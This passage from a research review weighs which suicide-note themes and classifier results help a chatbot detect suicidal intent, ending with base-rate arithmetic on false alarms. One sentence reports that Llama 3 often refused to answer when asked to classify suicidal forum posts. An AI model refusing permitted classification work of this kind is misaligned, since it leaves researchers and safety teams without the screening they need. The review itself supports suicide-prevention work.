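In the Sahar chats, however, burdensomeness was slightly less common in the urgent cases (odds ratio 0.88). The two results are compatible because Sueki and colleagues studied how strong users' suicidal thoughts were, while Levi-Belz and colleagues studied which suicidal users were in immediate danger. Someone who has felt like a burden for years may explain this at length on an ordinary bad night, but may write only about what is happening now in an emergency.

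Joiner and colleagues found that burdensomeness was more pronounced in the notes of people who died than in those of people who survived, which is harder to reconcile with the Sahar result. However, a decision to call the police is a poor stand-in for a death, and a note gives its writer more room to explain. For a chatbot, it seems safest to treat burdensomeness as a sign of suicidal thoughts and to judge urgency from other things the user writes.

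Apology is easier to study, because researchers can create a situation in which people feel they have let others down. Ishikawa and colleagues recruited 120 students at a Japanese university for a computer task. Each student believed they were on an online team of three, but the program simulated the two teammates. In each of six rounds, the student judged 15 times whether two letters were identical, and the team tried to beat a target score.

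The program showed half of the students false scores far below their teammates' and sent them increasingly critical messages from the teammates. The other half saw scores as good as their teammates' or better, and received encouragement. After every round, the students wrote a short message to each teammate, for a total of 12 messages. They also rated how much they felt like a burden, how much they felt they belonged and how much they wanted to quit. Two graduate students who did not know the hypothesis marked which messages contained an apology, and they agreed on every one.

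The researchers analysed data from 81 students, after excluding one because of an equipment fault and 38 who had realised that the teammates were not real. On average, 34% of a student's messages contained an apology in the high-burden condition, compared with 2% in the other condition. This amounted to about four apologies per student in the high-burden condition and one for every four or five students in the other. Within the high-burden group, students who felt like more of a burden apologised more often. Their sense of belonging made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for burden.

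This is a large effect, but it links apology to feeling like a burden in a game. Very few of the students reported suicidal thoughts, so nearly all of these apologies probably came from people who were not suicidal. The students had also just received complaints about their performance, and people normally apologise in response to a complaint. Ishikawa and colleagues recognise this problem, and add that people in Japan often apologise out of politeness, for example when slightly late. Their data give more support to their statement that apologies do not directly indicate suicide risk than to their conclusion that an apology can be an important sign of a crisis.

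Chatbot users apologise for typing errors, long messages and repeated questions, so the chatbot has to consider what the user is sorry for. "Sorry, one more question about my CV" needs no attention, but "I'm sorry for what this will do to Mum" refers to a harm that hasn't happened yet. Someone about to drop out of university could also write that, so the chatbot should next find out what "this" is.

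### Farewell

A goodbye in a suicide note is final because the writer expects to die. In a chat, it usually means the user has finished for the day. "Goodbye, and thanks for putting up with me" could be someone's last message or the end of an hour of questions about tax. "This is the last time I'll write to you" could also come from a person cancelling a subscription.

The closing lines of suicide notes are about as short as chat messages. *Cognitive networks detect structural patterns and emotional complexity in suicide notes* (Stella, Swanson and colleagues, 2022) examined the last sentence of each of the 139 notes that Teixeira and colleagues had used. These sentences averaged 16 words, and their words were more strongly associated with sadness and fear than those in the rest of the notes, but also with joy, trust and anticipation. A goodbye that mixes grief and warmth may therefore be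 a better sign of suicidal intent than the word "goodbye". But the comparison was only with other parts of the same notes, and a retirement speech may contain the same mixture. The researchers also treated every last sentence as a farewell, although some notes may end with an instruction or an afterthought.

Almost no figures exist for farewells in everyday messages. Synnott and colleagues counted goodbyes only in posts that announced a suicide. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, used about 30 labels to describe what American teenagers typed on their phones, but none for farewells. Their coders saw only text that a list of suicide-related terms had flagged, so they would probably never have seen a goodbye that mentioned neither death nor self-harm.

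Without such figures, how seriously a chatbot should take a goodbye depends on the conversation. A goodbye is more worrying if the user has talked about suicide before, or is saying goodbye to people who are not in the chat ("Tell my brother I said goodbye").

### Instructions and putting affairs in order

Instructions usually take a different form in a chat than in a note. Ruth's line to Tom about the car papers became, in her imagined chats, a question about putting the car in his name. A classifier trained to recognise instructions to relatives could easily miss that question, because it is a request for help with paperwork.

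Other examples might be "How do I write a will without a solicitor?", "Who takes a dog if its owner dies?" and "How can my sister get my passwords if something happens to me?" New parents ask questions like these, as do people who are going abroad or have just sorted out a dead relative's accounts. None of these questions alone is a reason to suspect suicidal intent.

Several such questions together add less evidence than they seem to, because one ordinary cause, such as preparing for heart surgery, can explain them all. A statement about not wanting to live adds much more. If a user writes on Monday, "I don't want to be alive by the summer," and on Thursday asks who would take the dog, the first message makes the second more concerning than any number of questions about paperwork could. Context can also reduce concern, for example if the user mentioned the date of an operation a week earlier.

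Research on forum posts treats preparation in a similar way. *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* (Ptaszynski, Zasko-Zielinska and colleagues, 2021) says that a full declaration of suicidal intent on a forum can include a wish to die and how long it has lasted, readiness to act, reasons, a method, anything holding the writer back, and preparations such as a will or a suicide note. The significance of a will depends on the other elements.

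The Sahar study offers only indirect evidence. Language about a specific suicide plan with intent to carry it out was the strongest predictor of an urgent chat (odds ratio 1.77). But Sahar's volunteers usually alert a supervisor when a user discloses such a plan, so the plan helped determine which chats counted as urgent. The category is also about plans for the suicide, not arrangements for afterwards, such as a pet's care. Nobody seems to have measured how often suicidal users ask about wills, pets or passwords compared with other users.

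### Love and gratitude

Affection is so common in suicide notes that "love" was the most central word in a network of their vocabulary. Teixeira and colleagues built the network by linking words that occur next to each other in a note, and measured a word's centrality by how few steps separate it from all the others. None of the 40 most central words was directly about suicide or death.

Stella and colleagues counted 1,054 different positive words in the notes and only 426 negative ones. The positive words also tended to cluster together, except in what people wrote about themselves. In a second network, based on who does what to whom in each sentence, 19% of the words around "I" were negative, compared with 12% elsewhere. About a third of the negative words were connected to the rest of the network only through "I". On the whole, people wrote warmly about others but negatively about themselves.

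A program that looks for negative feeling could miss a suicide note. Take the message "You have all been so good to me. I love you. Be happy." A program that adds a point for each positive word and subtracts one for each negative word would count "good", "love" and "happy", score the message +3, and classify it as cheerful. Scoring what users write about themselves separately from what they write about others would help with longer texts, but it would still miss this message, which contains nothing negative about the writer.

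The networks don't show that love is a sign of suicidal intent. Teixeira and colleagues compared the notes with a word-association task, in which people name the first words that come to mind. "Love" was less central in that task than in the notes, but it might be as central in wedding speeches as it was in the notes. A parent planning a birthday party could easily write "I love my girls more than anything."

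A user's thanks may suggest that they feel helped. Sueki and Ito (2019), in *Relationship Between Expression of Gratitude and the Success of Email Counseling*, studied 197 users of the Japanese service and found that 83 thanked the counsellor in their second email. Of these, 66% later showed a better mood or sought further help, compared with 30% of the others. Those who gave thanks were also less likely to have ever attempted suicide (34% against 52%). The same raters judged both the thanks and the outcome from the emails, so a grateful tone could have influenced how they rated the outcome.

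Gratitude is poor evidence that someone is safe now, even if it does predict a better outcome. Among the users who gave thanks, 72% were having suicidal thoughts when they filled in the questionnaire, compared with 82% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. A chatbot that became less careful after "Thank you, that really helps" would make a mistake with many of these users.

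### Escape and narrowed thinking

In a note, the wish to escape makes death look like relief, and narrowed thinking makes it seem the only way to get that relief. The wish is easy to express in one line, such as "I just want it all to stop." But a parent whose baby has cried since four in the morning or someone with a migraine might write the same thing, so the reader has to know what "it" refers to.

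In the survey by Madsen and Harris, escaping pain and a more general desire to escape together made up 30% of all reasons for wanting to die, and both themes predicted stronger suicidal symptoms. In the Sahar chats, a sense of being trapped was associated with urgent cases during much of the conversation, though only weakly (an odds ratio of 1.10 about 70% of the way through). Emotional pain without that sense of being trapped seems less specific to urgent cases, as it was more typical of the less urgent chats (an odds ratio of 0.87).

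Narrowed thinking is harder to recognise in a single message. "It's this or nothing" could be about buying a house. A better sign is how a user responds to alternatives. If a chatbot suggests calling a sister, seeing a doctor and taking a week off work, and the user answers each time that it won't change anything, the pattern suggests narrowed thinking, even though each answer could be true. This may be why rigid thinking became more prominent from about the middle of the Sahar chats. Over the whole chat, it had an odds ratio of 1.19, one of the higher figures in the study.

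*Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, a study of children and adolescents, cites earlier research that linked suicidality with absolute words such as "completely" and "none". Fekete and colleagues also found more absolute words in Hungarian notes by suicidal writers. But people often exaggerate in chat ("this printer never works"), so counting such words in one short message would reveal very little about suicidal intent.

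### What live messages contain and notes usually lack

The clearest signal in live text is a plain statement such as "I want to kill myself." Ptaszynski and colleagues point out that a suicide note doesn't need one, because the people who find the note normally know that the writer is dead. The writer can go straight to the explanation. A chatbot knows only what the user has disclosed, and a classifier trained only on notes would have too few plain statements to learn from, given their importance in chat.

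Wang, Yu and Tian (2018), in *Exploring Behavior of People with Suicidal Ideation*, searched 560,000 comments under a student's farewell post on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and found 4,489 in which users explicitly said they were suicidal. Nearly three quarters of these only expressed the thought. The rest contained several themes that coding schemes for suicide notes rarely include.

Ambivalence is probably the most important of these signals, but the study can't show how common it is. The coders discarded comments by people who said they wanted neither to live nor to die, because these did not state suicidal ideation explicitly enough. Unlike most people who leave a note, a chatbot user may still be undecided about whether to die and may write, "Part of me wants to die and part of me wants to see my sister's baby." It is harder to imagine an innocent reason for writing this, though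 song lyrics and fiction can contain similar lines. Ambivalence reveals something the person still cares about, but it doesn't make the danger small.

Fear of dying appeared in 11% of the Weibo comments. "I want to die but I'm too scared" differs from "I'm scared of dying", which may come from someone with health anxiety who badly wants to live. Both mention fear, so a classifier needs the words "I want to die" to tell them apart. Fear may keep some people from attempting suicide, but everyone in this group had also said they were suicidal, and fear can fade.

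Questions about means made up 6% of the comments. Nurses, crime novelists and worried parents may also ask about means, and "What's the quickest way to go?" may be a question about travel. Sueki's Japanese report on the email service, *どのようなメールの返信が自殺予防的か* ("What kind of email reply prevents suicide?"), suggests that such questions matter when the person is already distressed. Sueki compared the 150 most frequent words in users' first five emails with the users' scores for suicidal ideation. Users who wrote "method", "die" or "suicide" more often had higher scores, while those who wrote "anxiety" more often had lower ones. Sueki suggests that anxious people are still thinking about how to live. Because 150 words were tested, one or two of the six associations found could be due to chance, but those for "die" and "method" probably are not.

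People who ask for company may want someone to die with or someone to talk to. The first kind of request appeared in 7% of the Weibo comments and was more common (16%) among the 204 users whom Wang and colleagues linked to the spread of suicidal thoughts in the community. A chatbot user is more likely to write, "Can you stay and talk for a while?" Most people who send that are probably bored or lonely, but after a disclosure of suicidal thoughts it may mean that the person is afraid of being alone with those thoughts. Loneliness was associated with urgent chats at Sahar (odds ratio 1.16).

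Self-dislike also deserves more weight in chat than the coding of notes suggests. The Chilean coders seldom found self-blame, but a negative view of oneself was the most common reason in Madsen and Harris's survey and the strongest predictor of suicidal symptoms. It also stood out in the counselling emails studied by Sueki and colleagues. The audience may partly explain the difference. A person writing to family for the last time may want to comfort them, while someone typing to a stranger or a program can write "I'm worthless" without expecting to hurt anybody. Similar words can also be harmless, such as "I'm useless" from someone who has just burned dinner.

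### Slang, irony and other languages

Teenagers often use the language of suicide as a joke. "Three exams in one day, kms" ("kill myself") is usually a complaint about exams. Bloom and colleagues had staff read all 8,247 entries that their list of terms had flagged in one group of teenagers at elevated risk. Only 53% of the entries were about suicide at all. The researchers estimate that 20% of those were jokes or exaggeration, and that 14.5% expressed the teenager's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour and did not seem to staff to be joking.

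Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour joked about suicide no more often than other teenagers receiving the same assessments, but they made serious statements about their own current suicidal thoughts or behaviour much more often (odds ratio 3.27). A joke is therefore weak evidence of risk, and it isn't evidence of safety, because suicidal people make the same jokes. The staff who classified the entries saw only what each teenager had typed, not the other person's replies, and a friend who knows the teenager might have classified some entries differently.

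Words about death are just as unreliable on Reddit, where people also use them to discuss games. Ptaszynski and colleagues found that such words indicated a suicidal post only when they appeared with certain other features, such as first-person pronouns or references to the future. When they appeared with apostrophes, they were misleading even in forums with many suicidal posts. The reason is unclear, and the pattern may be specific to that collection.

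Slang also changes, partly because teenagers know that adults monitor what they type, so any fixed list of terms will become outdated. Bloom and colleagues' list contained only English terms, and translating it would not be enough. In Sueki's counselling emails, "a little" (少し) was associated with weaker suicidal ideation, because people mostly used it to say that writing had calmed them a little. An English speaker might say "a bit better" or "slightly calmer" instead, and in another setting the Japanese word would not indicate weaker ideation. Apologies are also hard to translate, since a polite phrase in one language may be a confession of guilt in another. The live evidence for most of these signals comes from one or two languages, so a service that operates in 50 would have to test each signal again in the others.

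### The signals compared

In the table, "strength" means how well a signal separates suicidal writers from others. The ratings are judgements based on the studies described so far.

| Signal | Strength in notes | Strength in a short chat message | Context it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | Uncertain; did not separate people who died from survivors | Moderate for suicidal thoughts, no clear value for urgency | What the user has given up on |
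| Burden | Mixed; stronger in notes by people who died than by survivors, but also common in simulated notes | Moderate for suicidal thoughts, weak for urgency | Whether the user thinks others would be better off if they died |
| Apology | Weak; almost as common in simulated notes | Very weak | What the user is sorry for |
| Farewell | Moderate, from small samples | Untested; probably weak alone | Earlier disclosures, and who the goodbye is for |
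| Instructions and affairs | Moderate, from small samples | Untested; probably very weak alone | A wish to die, or an ordinary reason such as surgery |
| Love and gratitude | Weak, though very common | Very weak, and no proof of safety | What the user writes about themselves |
| Wish to escape | Common, but little tested against other writing | Moderate | What the user wants to escape from |
| Narrowed thinking | Weak against simulated notes | Weak in one message, moderate over several | How the user responds to alternatives |
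| Plain statement of suicidal intent | Often unnecessary in a note | Strong | Whether it is serious, current and about the user |
| Ambivalence about dying | Little studied | Probably moderate, but coders often leave it out | What the user still cares about |
| Fear of dying | Little studied | Strong only with a stated wish to die | Whether the user wants to live |
| Questions about means | Little studied | Moderate to strong in a distressed user | The reason for asking |
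| Request for company | Little studied | Weak alone | Earlier disclosures, and what kind of company |
| Self-dislike | Mixed; coders seldom mark self-blame, but words around "I" are more negative | Moderate | Whether it persists after the immediate annoyance |

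## Do classifiers trained on suicide notes work on other texts?

Suicide notes might be useful for training classifiers, even though most of their themes are poor evidence of suicidal intent in a single chat message. A classifier can combine dozens of weak signals, including some that no human coder would notice. Computer scientists have trained classifiers on suicide notes for nearly two decades, often with impressive scores. The relevance of those scores to chatbots depends on which other texts the classifiers had to distinguish from the notes.

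### The 2011 shared task

In 2011, 24 teams competed in a shared task to label the emotions in suicide notes. The organisers gave every team the same data and scored their programs in the same way. *Sentiment Analysis of Suicide Notes* (Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues, 2012) describes how the organisers prepared the notes, which came from 1,319 people who died by suicide. Shneidman had collected some of the notes, and Cincinnati Children's Hospital the others. A transcriptionist typed out each note with its spelling mistakes, and the organisers changed every woman's name to Jane and every man's to John.

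Most of the annotators were volunteers who had lost someone to suicide, and the organisers found many of them through online bereavement groups. Each volunteer practised on ten notes and had to match the reference labels at least half the time before moving on to 50 more. The 15 labels were abuse, anger, blame, fear, guilt, hopelessness, sorrow, forgiveness, happiness or peacefulness, hopefulness, love, pride, thankfulness, instructions and information. The list had no label for burdensomeness or farewell.

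The corpus contains about 900 suicide notes, according to *Deep cascaded multitask framework for detection of temporal orientation, sentiment and emotion* (Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya, 2022). At least three people annotated each note, and a sentence kept a label if two or more of them had chosen it. The annotators often disagreed, and in about 37% of sentences only one person had chosen a particular label. Agreement was 0.546 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Pestian and colleagues think part of the disagreement reflects the personal perspective each reader brings to such emotional material.

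### How the programs scored

The organisers ranked the programs by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (called recall and precision in computer science).

F1 = 2 × (positive predictive value × sensitivity) / (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

Suppose ten sentences in a set of notes express hopelessness, and a program flags eight sentences, six of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 6/10 = 0.60 and its positive predictive value is 6/8 = 0.75, so its F1 is 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. F1 is high only when both measures are high. If the program flagged just one sentence, correctly, its positive predictive value would be 1.00, but its F1 would be 0.18 because it missed the other nine.

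The best program, from the Open University, had an F1 of 0.61 (sensitivity 0.65, positive predictive value 0.58), and the worst had an F1 of 0.30. Of the 1,272 correct labels in the test notes, 38 were found by every program and 118 by none. The programs therefore made largely different mistakes, and combining them might have worked better than using any single one.

Pestian and colleagues point out that many F1 scores came close to the agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, and suggest that human-like performance was achievable. This comparison is weak because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not, and Pestian and colleagues concede that the relation between the two measures is unclear.

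Rare labels are difficult for this kind of program because it has few examples to learn from, and those examples may have little wording in common. The scoring also gave the teams little reason to work on them. The organisers pooled all the labels before calculating F1 (micro-averaging), so a program could ignore a label that occurred ten times in the test notes and lose almost nothing. The team from Oslo trained classifiers for only six labels and still came fifth. Macro-averaging, which takes the mean of the labels' separate F1 scores, would have penalised ignoring rare labels much more heavily. Pestian and colleagues don't report scores for individual labels, so readers can't tell how well any program recognised, for example, fear or abuse.

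The organisers intended the corpus to be permanently available, but Ghosh and colleagues report that it later went out of use because of privacy concerns. Ghosh's team instead used a collection of more than 350 notes from newspapers, blogs and similar sources. Three annotators applied the same 15 labels to its 4,932 sentences, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.61. The best program had an average sensitivity of 61%. The notes and the scoring differ from those of 2011, so this result doesn't show how much the methods had improved, but recognising emotions in notes was clearly still hard.

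For a chatbot, the main limitation of the shared task is that every sentence came from someone who had died by suicide, so the programs learned to sort the contents of suicide notes but not to detect whether a text was suicidal.

### Telling notes from other writing

Matykiewicz, Duch and Pestian (2009), in *Clustering semantic spaces of suicide notes and newsgroups articles*, tried to separate 866 suicide notes from 4,000 posts in four internet discussion groups about guns, the Middle East, other political topics and religion. They used clustering, in which a program groups texts with similar vocabulary without being told which ones are notes. When set to form two groups, the best programs separated the notes from the posts almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.97 and 0.99.

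The posts were about completely different subjects from the notes, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. Words such as "gun", "law", "Israel" and "Clinton" were typical of the posts, so a program could separate the two by topic using little more than these words. Matykiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the newsgroups partly for convenience, and that blogs or emails by people with suicidal thoughts would have been an ideal comparison.

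When they asked for four groups, the notes split into an emotional group, with words such as "love", "forgive" and "hope", and a practical group, with words such as "bank", "check" and "notify". The practical notes were harder to separate from the posts. In the comparison with the religious newsgroup, the practical group contained 192 notes and 36 posts, and the emotional group 395 notes and 12 posts. This fits the earlier finding that instructions mean little without other evidence.

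Schoene and Dethlefs (2016), in *Automatic Identification of Suicide Notes from Linguistic and Sentiment Features*, made a much better comparison, between 142 genuine notes, 142 posts about love or happiness, and 142 posts from an online group for people struggling with depression and loneliness. One of the researchers labelled the emotions in every text, using the 2011 categories but leaving out abuse, anger and blame because there were too few examples. Using these labels and linguistic features, their best program classified 86.6% of the texts correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Emotions alone gave 78.6%, and linguistic features alone gave 75.4%.

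This result suggests that suicide notes differ from depressed people's writing, but the differences may have little to do with suicidal intent. The feature with the largest weight in the program's formula for suicide notes was an opening term of endearment, such as "Dear". Forgiveness came next, followed by signs such as "&" in place of "and". Guilt and instructions also counted towards a note, while fear and sorrow counted against one. An email such as "Dear all, please forgive the late agenda & bring your own mugs" would have four of the features that point to a suicide note. Some notes were 60 years old and all the posts came from one website, so the program may have learned to recognise old letters. The posts were selected at random, so some of the people in the depression group may also have been suicidal.

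*Automatic identification of suicide notes with a transformer-based deep learning model* (Zhang, Schoene and Ananiadou, 2021) used a transformer, the type of neural network also used in today's language models, to distinguish 659 suicide notes from 431 last statements by prisoners executed in Texas and 2,000 everyday posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as fitness and parenting. The last statements are a good comparison because the prisoners were also saying goodbye, often with love and apologies, but most presumably did not want to die. The F1 was 0.95 overall and 0.88 for suicide notes alone, and the model missed about 11 of the roughly 99 notes in the test set.

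However, many of the 659 texts may not have been suicide notes. The researchers had too few notes by people known to have died, so they added posts from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, without knowing whether the writers had died. They merged the two sets after comparing them with the word-counting program LIWC and finding only a few differences of at least medium size. But those differences included emotions and the use of "you", which both help distinguish a letter to family from a post about one's own distress. Similar word counts also can't show that the two groups of writers had the same intentions.

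The merged collection looks different from other collections of notes. In the 2011 corpus, words for positive emotions made up 5.5% of the average note and words for negative emotions 2.1%. In the merged set, the figures are 3.7% and 4.1%, and words about family are about half as frequent as in the 2011 corpus. The researchers used different versions of LIWC, which may account for some of this, but one would expect negative words to outnumber positive ones if many of the texts were posts by distressed people rather than farewells. We therefore can't tell from the score of 0.88 how well the program recognises either genuine notes or suicidal posts, because Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for the two kinds of text together.

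### No direct test on live messages

A search found no study that trained a classifier on genuine suicide notes alone and tested it on forum posts, crisis-line chats or messages to a chatbot. That would be an obvious next step, and suitable test material exists. *Between Help and Harm*, for example, uses 2,252 user messages selected from 12 public collections of mental health conversations and sorted into six categories of crisis.

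Studies of other kinds of text suggest that a classifier trained on suicide notes would lose much of its accuracy on other texts. Bloom and colleagues tested two existing lists of suicide-related terms, developed for a crisis text line and for online mental health care, on what teenagers typed on their phones. Both did worse than a list the researchers had adapted to teenagers' language, which had an F1 of 0.68. The adapted list scored only 0.40 in a younger group at lower risk, probably in large part because suicide-related entries were much rarer there. All of these texts were typed by living people, mostly in short messages, so they probably differ less from one another than handwritten suicide notes differ from chat.

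Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on Reddit posts. It detected 97% of the suicidal posts in a test set from the same forums, and 88% of 1,605 posts that another language model had written to express suicidal thoughts only indirectly. The drop is modest, but the second set contained no harmless posts, so the test could not show whether BERT would also flag ordinary sadness.

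### Classifiers trained on crisis chats

Crisis services have reason to build their own classifiers because many answer people in the order they write, so someone in immediate danger may wait behind someone who isn't. In 2020, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in the United States could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*.

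*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis service based in Utah. Counsellors had rated the person's risk after each conversation, and 14.7% of the ratings were moderate or higher. The researchers first trained a language model on another 120,000 SafeUT conversations to adapt it to how people write there. They then trained it on most of the rated conversations, with each message marked as the client's or the counsellor's, and tested it on conversations it had not seen.

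The model's AUC was 0.90. It found 62% of the higher-risk conversations, and 60% of those it flagged were higher-risk, for an F1 of 0.61. A simpler program that weighted words and word pairs by their frequency had almost the same AUC (0.88) but found only 40% of the higher-risk conversations. A program can have a high AUC and still miss many cases, because AUC measures how well it ranks conversations and doesn't depend on the cutoff its developers choose.

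Four reviewers then read the conversations that the model and the counsellor had rated differently. They agreed with the model in 15 of the 32 cases it had supposedly missed. The paper is inconsistent about the 33 supposed false alarms. Its table shows that the reviewers considered 13 to be higher-risk, but its text implies about 20. Either way, some of the apparent errors may have been the counsellors' rather than the model's. But counsellors could also see a client's earlier contacts with the service, which might have justified a rating that seemed wrong from one conversation.

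The Sahar program, described in the previous section, had a harder task because all the users were suicidal. It found 49% of the urgent chats, and 47% of the chats it flagged were urgent. Levi-Belz and colleagues also had three clinical psychologists reread 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels. Agreement between the psychologists' judgements and those labels had a kappa of 0.73.

The scores fall as the texts that a program has to tell apart become more alike:

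| Study | Task | Share of texts in the target group | F1 for the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matykiewicz and colleagues | Notes or newsgroup posts | 46% | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Notes and suicidal posts, or last statements and everyday posts | 21% | 0.88 |
| Broadbent and colleagues | Higher-risk or lower-risk crisis chats | 15% | 0.61 |
| Levi-Belz and colleagues | Urgent or other suicidal chats | 9% | 0.48 |

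F1 fell partly because it tends to be lower when the target group is rarer. But AUC doesn't depend on how common the group is, and it also fell, from 0.90 for the SafeUT chats to 0.69 for the Sahar chats. The methods also differed, since the Sahar program only counted phrases from a fixed list. Even so, a chatbot's classifier has to distinguish suicidal users from unhappy ones, which is much closer to the crisis services' task than to separating farewell letters from arguments about gun law.

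Labelled crisis chats include messages from people who are distressed but not at high risk of suicide, which collections of suicide notes lack. They also preserve the order of the messages and the replies to questions. The labels come from someone who could ask the writer what a message meant, whereas a person coding a note has to guess. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) makes a similar point about calls, which a trained operator assesses as they happen.

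Labels based on a person's whole history can draw on even more information. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, had four experts read the complete counselling histories of 100 young users of a German crisis service and rate 16 risk factors, such as earlier attempts, recent losses and substance abuse. The median user in the highest risk group had sent 370 messages over 33 sessions, compared with 74 over 7 in the lowest. People at higher risk may send more messages because they need more support, but a longer history also gives raters more chances to find a risk factor, just as a longer suicide note does for coders.

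Crisis chats also have weaknesses as data. The labels record what a counsellor believed, not what happened to the person afterwards. The SafeUT model's input also included the counsellors' messages. Counsellors who suspect danger ask about plans and safety, so the model may partly have detected their concern. It might do worse with a chatbot that never asks such questions.

People who contact a crisis service have already decided to seek help, but many chatbot users haven't. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* describes classifiers for crisis chats and hotlines as the most developed work in this field, but concludes that they have not been shown to be ready for real-time decisions about adolescents. One reason is that many studies combine suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour under a single label.

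### Language models on the same tasks

Developers no longer need to train a separate program for each task. They can describe the categories to a general language model in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, or fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled texts. The 2011 corpus has been withdrawn, so it is difficult to repeat the shared task with current models, but researchers have tested language models on live text.

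In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) labelled posts from a Dutch forum for teenagers, 569 of which disclosed the writer's suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Llama 3, a small and now old model, found only 34% of these posts with prompting alone, partly because it often refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it found 91%, and 92% of the posts it flagged did disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

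The published F1 scores were 0.74 before fine-tuning and 0.96 after, but the first result was poorer than 0.74 suggests. Both scores are weighted averages over suicidal and non-suicidal posts, and most of the posts were non-suicidal, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.60. The fine-tuned model also did fairly well (0.88) on posts that mentioned suicide without disclosing it, which a classifier trained on notes would probably never have seen.

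Prompted models can also raise too many false alarms. On the teenagers' phone entries, GPT-4o mini found 86% of the suicide-related entries, the same share as the researchers' word list. But only 36% of the entries it flagged were suicide-related, compared with 57% for the list. A small language model may therefore be no better than a carefully chosen word list.

The prompt can change the result greatly. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 three versions of the same task. When the prompt asked for a balanced expert judgement, GPT-5 found 85% of the suicidal Reddit posts and had an F1 of 0.85. When the prompt told it to be highly sensitive, it found nearly all of them, but its F1 fell to 0.71. Half the posts in the dataset were suicidal, so flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.67.

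BERT scored 0.97 on these posts, but this doesn't prove that it detects suicidal intent better than GPT-5. The dataset labels every post from a forum called SuicideWatch as suicidal and every post from a forum for teenagers as non-suicidal. These labels would be wrong for a worried friend who asked SuicideWatch for advice, or for a suicidal teenager who posted in the other forum. BERT was trained on these labels, while GPT-5 had to classify the posts by their content, so some of the answers counted as GPT-5's errors may have been correct.

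Song and colleagues also had a language model check each post for features such as a plan, a figure of speech and a hint of farewell, and combined its answers with BERT's. This raised the F1 on Reddit only from 0.97 to 0.98, but raised the share of indirect posts detected from 88% to 99%. Farewell, a traditional category in coding suicide notes, may therefore be useful alongside other features, though these figures don't isolate its contribution.

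The broadest recent comparison, *SuiChat-CN*, tested more than 40 language models on conversations from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide. The researchers divided the chats into 13,312 segments, each averaging 19 messages from four or five people. The models placed each segment in one of six categories: no risk, depressive emotion, suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour, a suicide attempt, or encouragement of suicide and verbal aggression. The scores are macro-averages, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

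With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.72, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.76 and the best model, Seed-OSS-36B, 0.77. In 38% of the high-risk segments, the only signs of risk were indirect expressions, such as slang or words that sound like the intended ones, which a list of obvious terms would have missed. When the researchers removed the rest of the conversation and kept only the suspicious message, Seed-OSS-36B fell to 0.71 and GPT-5 to 0.69, but a few models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, did slightly better.

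Some models had serious weaknesses that their overall scores did not show. Of the six models whose results the researchers break down by category, five each correctly classified between 45% and 59% of the segments about a suicide attempt. DeepSeek-R1 correctly classified 82%, although its overall accuracy was about the same as the others'. Anyone choosing a model for a safety system would need the figures for each category, which the organisers of the 2011 task did not publish either.

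Fine-tuning on the group chats helped small models most. Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, rose from 0.48 to 0.88, well above any larger model that was only prompted. This is the clearest evidence that labelled examples of live conversation are still valuable, even with capable general models. The improvement may be exaggerated, however, because many of the labels came from a vote among 17 language models, and a fine-tuned model could score well by learning to reproduce those votes. The researchers also excluded the 36% of cases on which too few of the 17 models agreed, which removed many of the hardest conversations.

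## How often would an alarm be right when few users are suicidal?

In the classifier studies compared above, between 9% and 46% of the texts belonged to the group the classifier was meant to detect. The share of people with suicidal intent is far smaller among users of a general chatbot, so even a classifier that makes very few errors will raise many of its alarms about people who are not suicidal.

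### From the phrase to the intent

Suicide notes can show how often people who died by suicide used a certain phrase. A chatbot needs the chance that a user who types the phrase is suicidal, which can be very different. Foster found apology or shame in 74% of notes, but that doesn't mean 74% of people who apologise are suicidal.

Bayes' rule connects the two. In odds form, it is:

odds of intent after the phrase = odds of intent before the phrase × likelihood ratio

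The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Suicide notes can be used to estimate only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and the usual comparison groups are a poor basis for estimating the denominator. Researchers can't estimate the starting odds from these texts, because they decide how many of each kind to collect.

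The goodbyes in the Los Angeles notes, which had a likelihood ratio of 3.3, show how much the starting odds matter. There were equal numbers of genuine and simulated notes, so the starting odds were 1 to 1, and 10 of the 13 notes with a goodbye (77%) were genuine. If the same ratio held in a population where one person in 667 is suicidal, the odds after a goodbye would be 3.3 to 666, a probability of about 0.5%.

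### A calculation for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or about one in 667, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculated that this would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users.

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It would correctly flag about 1.2 million of the 1.35 million users with signs of intent. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 898.65 million, or about 9.0 million people. Only about 12% of the flagged users would have signs of intent.

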